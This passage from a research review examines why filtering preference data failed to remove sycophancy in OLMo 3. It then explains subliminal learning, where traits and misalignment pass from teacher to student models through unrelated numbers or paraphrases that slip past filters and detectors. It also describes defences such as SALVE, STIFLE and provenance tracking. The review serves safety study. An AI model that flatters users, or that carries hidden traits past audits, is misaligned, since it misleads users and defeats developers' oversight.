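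Blank and colleagues then tried to filter the data with Goodfire's behaviour vector, which had cut harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 63%. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs hardly reduced sycophancy. Training on 75,000 random Qwen pairs, less than 30% of the full dataset, produced about as much sycophancy as training on all of it. This is better evidence that the influence is spread out than the failed filtering, which could also be explained by a score that measured the wrong thing.

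A test with a different score supports the same conclusion. The score measures how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the probability of a pair's accepted response relative to its rejected one. Blank and colleagues trained a model on the 25,000 Qwen pairs with the highest scores. With OLMo 3's own training settings, this model was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs, and with other settings the difference was under 3 percentage points. In an older preference dataset, the same score did identify pairs that increase sycophancy, so it can find such pairs when they are present.

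Swapping every label gave a rate of 0.6%, but it is not a remedy because it teaches the model to write like Qwen3-0.6B. The model's accuracy on the full question set also fell from 58% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer named an option.

### How much of the sycophancy was there already

The rise from 12% to 32% also depends on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues tried six more challenges that name a particular wrong answer, such as "Someone thinks it might be B". Under these, the model abandoned its correct answer 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after. The model already abandoned correct answers readily, and preference training made it do so under weaker pressure. The elicitation explanation may therefore cover part of this case too.

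*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also supports this. It used older benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models, and found that most of it was in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training often added little or nothing. In two of the three model families, the preference data projected onto a sycophancy direction about as strongly as the fine-tuning data did.

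How developers make the pairs also matters. Blank and colleagues found that the sycophancy rate of Tülu 3, another open model, fell from 11% to 7% during its original preference training. When they replaced the responses in its preference data with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

Human preference data may show another pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human choices and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement varied with the topic and with whether the user was right. A filter would have more to remove from data like this, but it would need to distinguish deserved agreement from flattery.

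### When filtering can work

Filtering has worked when only a distinct part of the data taught the behaviour, as with the OLMo 2 preference data, the half-good, half-bad datasets that Kowal and colleagues used, and refusal in OLMo 3. Where filtering failed, either the model already had the behaviour before the training stage whose data was filtered, or so much of the data could produce it that what remained after filtering was always enough.

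A developer can check for both problems before running any attribution. If training only on coding problems brings out the behaviour, a filter on the rest of the data is unlikely to remove it. Training on random subsets of increasing size shows how much of the data a filter would have to catch. Reducing sycophancy to 14% by deleting random Qwen pairs would mean keeping only 10,000 of the 125,000 and also dropping the GPT-judged pairs. A low count of explicit examples is not a reliable guide, as the documents about valid feelings show.

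An influence too small to detect in single examples can still show up in an average. Suppose the difference between the accepted and rejected responses has an average projection of 0.02 onto a trait direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one pair then has about a 51% chance of pointing towards the trait, which is useless for choosing what to delete. But the average over 125,000 pairs has a standard error of only 0.003, so the shift is easy to detect. Sun, Conmy and Engels used a similar approach on OLMo 3's preference data in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They used only differences in hidden states, without training a model, to predict how OLMo 3's values would change. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74.

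With a warning of this kind, a developer can change how the data is made instead of searching for examples to delete. Blank and colleagues suggest taking accepted and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose from a large pool of models. A developer can also leave the responses unchanged and use inoculation prompting, one of the methods that Bhalla and colleagues tested on their planted traits. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

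## Subliminal learning: training data that does not resemble what it teaches

The Qwen preference pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic even though almost none of them showed sycophancy. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues told one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a baseline model.

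Code and worked maths solutions also transmitted traits. Teacher models that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect seemed to require that the teacher and student share an origin. It appeared when both came from the same base model, but not when their training had started from different random parameters.

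### Why a gradient step can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts with the same parameters as its teacher did, one small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. A simplified version of the proof shows why.

Suppose the teacher is the starting model with its parameters changed by a small amount δ, which includes the trait. On a prompt x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the table of rates at which the outputs change with each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

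η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

The dot product of this change with δ is η‖J(x)δ‖², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, even if x is only a prompt for numbers.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with δ = (1, 0) and η = 1. If J(x) is (0.1, 2) for one prompt, the student's parameters change by (0.01, 0.2). If J(x) is (0.1, −2) for another, they change by (0.01, −0.2). Each step mostly changes the second parameter, which has nothing to do with the trait, but those changes cancel, while the small changes along δ add up. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so its steps need not point towards the teacher.

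The proof covers a single small step and doesn't guarantee that the trait will show in the student's behaviour. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters were altered, whereas the owl teacher was only given an instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed direction to the teacher's hidden states, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's hidden states in a similar direction. The gradients on those numbers had a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction, as in the two-parameter example. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

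Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree in part. In their experiments on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students learned such a direction when the researchers had steered the teacher with one, but not when they had given it an instruction. They argue that the link between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of the model's parameters. Adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student share, which should have weakened a link that depended on meaning, made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

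### Teachers and students with different origins

A shared origin helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much that preference had risen in those runs.

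| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A developer can therefore reduce the risk by taking number-like data from an unrelated model. This is less effective in another common form of distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that traits did not transfer consistently better in this form when the teacher and student came from the same model.

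Changing the training method is not a reliable defence either. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small added set, but Tang and colleagues did the same with a 160-million-parameter model and saw transfer.

### Faithful paraphrases

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love an animal and had them paraphrase 1,000 sentences written by another model. An LLM judge scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on these paraphrases and compared it with a version trained on paraphrases from a copy that had not been told to love an animal.

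Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others disparaged the teacher's preferred animal, for example "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table gives the rise in the student's preference, in percentage points.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | – |
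| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

For dolphins and eagles, it made little difference whether the text was irrelevant or hostile. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences produced no significant rise, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. A second judge found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the hostility in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, which is probably too few to matter. But only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and no independent human reviewers checked the paraphrases.

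### What a search by meaning would find

Suppose an investigator uses the student's statement that it loves dolphins as a query. If the training data is the unrelated sentences, a nearest-neighbour lookup has nothing relevant to find, so it returns whatever is closest, perhaps a sentence about the sea. If the training data is the hostile sentences, the lookup returns insults about dolphins. These insults come from the data that taught the preference, but a reader would take them as evidence that the preference came from somewhere else.

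The lookup also can't separate the two teachers. Their paraphrases of a sentence mean the same thing, so a perfect measure of meaning would give both the same score, although only one set transmits the preference. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, that set contributes to the output without corroborating it.

Hadley and Gultepe point out that even if a perfect attribution method identified the right paraphrases, the relation between the data and the behaviour would still be unclear. An auditor reading a list of numbers can't tell why training on it makes a model prefer owls, so she would need a retraining test to check the method's answer.

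According to Hadley and Gultepe, language models didn't identify the trait from the data either. The original researchers tried using an LLM judge and also tried putting examples of the data in a model's prompt.

### The model's own activations

The model that learns from the numbers might represent them differently from an outside embedding model, in a way that reveals the trait. Hadley and Gultepe tested this with teachers steered towards one animal. They ran 512 of a teacher's number lists and 512 ordinary ones through the original model, before any training on the lists, and compared the average hidden states. The difference between the averages did not correlate with the direction for the teacher's animal. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states didn't change its favourite animal in any consistent way, and the words that became more likely had no visible connection with the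 teacher's animal.

This is a bad sign for projection as a way of scoring individual examples, since even an average over hundreds of lists showed nothing.

Gradients did somewhat better. In Gemma, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state correlated with the direction for the teacher's animal. The correlation was weaker in Llama. When the teacher had an instruction instead of a steering direction, the gradients revealed nothing in either model. Hadley and Gultepe had the correct directions to compare against, and doubt they would have recognised the signal without them.

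One likely reason for the difference is that a hidden state mainly describes the text so far, and one list of numbers looks much like another. In the teacher's lists, some numbers appear slightly more often than the untrained model predicts, and the gradient of the loss depends on that gap.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, got more encouraging results from hidden states. They averaged the last-token hidden states over a whole dataset, added the average to an untrained model while it answered questions, and used its answers to predict what training on the data would do. The datasets looked harmless but favoured a certain animal, place or politician. These are the percentages of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the favourite:

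| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method came close for pandas and the UK, but it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York when the true change was a steep fall. The researchers tried several strengths for the added vector and reported the best result, but a developer couldn't tell before training which strength would give it. They asked only about favourites they already knew, and they left scoring individual examples to future work.

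### Recovering the teacher's instruction

Another way to use the model is to ask which instruction would best explain the data. If a teacher wrote the numbers under an instruction to love cats, then giving the untrained model that same instruction should make those numbers more probable than any other instruction would. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove this for an idealised case and search for the instruction with a method called SALVE:

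1. Adjust a set of input vectors by gradient descent until they make the dataset as probable as possible. These vectors take the place of an instruction but don't correspond to words.
2. Ask the model to state its instruction, which turns the vectors into text.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that make the dataset most probable.

SALVE produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number data from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also asks the model to put the vectors into words did so in 17, and standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE usually worked even when training on the data had little effect on the student, so it can find a trait that one student doesn't learn but another might.

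Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on subsets of real preference data that an earlier selection method had chosen to instil sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that described the trait well, while runs on random preference data almost always produced generic instructions. The recovered instructions can include invented details, however. One from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being judgmental about carbs.

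SALVE explains a dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which examples matter. A single instruction may capture only the most obvious effect of a mixed dataset. The researchers also tested SALVE only on data built to have a hidden effect.

### Finding an unknown trait with STIFLE

Other defences require the developer to know the trait already. For example, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently. Ignoring these tokens in training prevents most of the transfer, but finding them requires knowing which traits to compare.

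Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid this requirement with a method called STIFLE. It takes several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each, and compares the changes in the parameters. The skills learned should differ from task to task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every change to about the same degree. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the table of how the changes vary and covary across datasets, STIFLE estimates the trait's direction as

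û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

When two directions vary independently, this weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose the average change is 1 along the trait direction, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 along a skill direction, with a variance of 4. The trait then gets a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 1.25, even though the skill's average change is five times as large.

The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of musical instruments, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. On every task, some strength of removal suppressed the animal preference without harming performance, though they didn't measure performance on code.

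To find out what the trait is, the developer pushes the model much further in the same direction. When pushed this far, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. It also named the animal when asked for its least favourite, so the direction may represent the animal more than a liking for it. When pushed further still, the model produced nonsense.

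Egan and colleagues note that STIFLE returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. STIFLE could also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor, a case they didn't test. All the tests used one model, and every teacher got its trait from an instruction. STIFLE compares changes in parameters, so its success doesn't show that hidden states contain the signal. The method also depends on knowing which datasets came from the same teacher.

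### Recording which model wrote the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data comes from and testing the model that generated it. If a developer records the source of their data and finds a bad trait in one model, they can remove or replace everything that model generated, even if it looks harmless. Removing data based on which model generated it worked well on OLMo 2, where the bad responses were also easy to recognise.

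A record of where training data came from needs more than the name of the model that generated it. The owl-loving teacher and an ordinary copy of the model differ only in their instructions, so a record of names alone would list their outputs under the same source. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and the prompts affect which traits the data passes on. When the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities, the record must name the teacher too. In the preference data that Hu and colleagues studied, the trait came from how existing pairs were selected, so the record must also cover selection.

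Testing the teacher may not show how strongly the student will pick up a trait, or exactly which trait it will pick up. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 related traits at a time, such as colours or cities. In 75% of cases, the probability of some other trait rose by a larger factor than the probability of the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald". An audit should therefore also test for related traits.

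Much existing data has no record of how it was made, and reconstructing one from the text is only a partial substitute. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) could distinguish generated passages about financial risk from human ones almost perfectly, but found that identifying where data came from is a separate problem from identifying which data is useful for training. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) likewise treats such records as a prerequisite for attribution, not a replacement for it.
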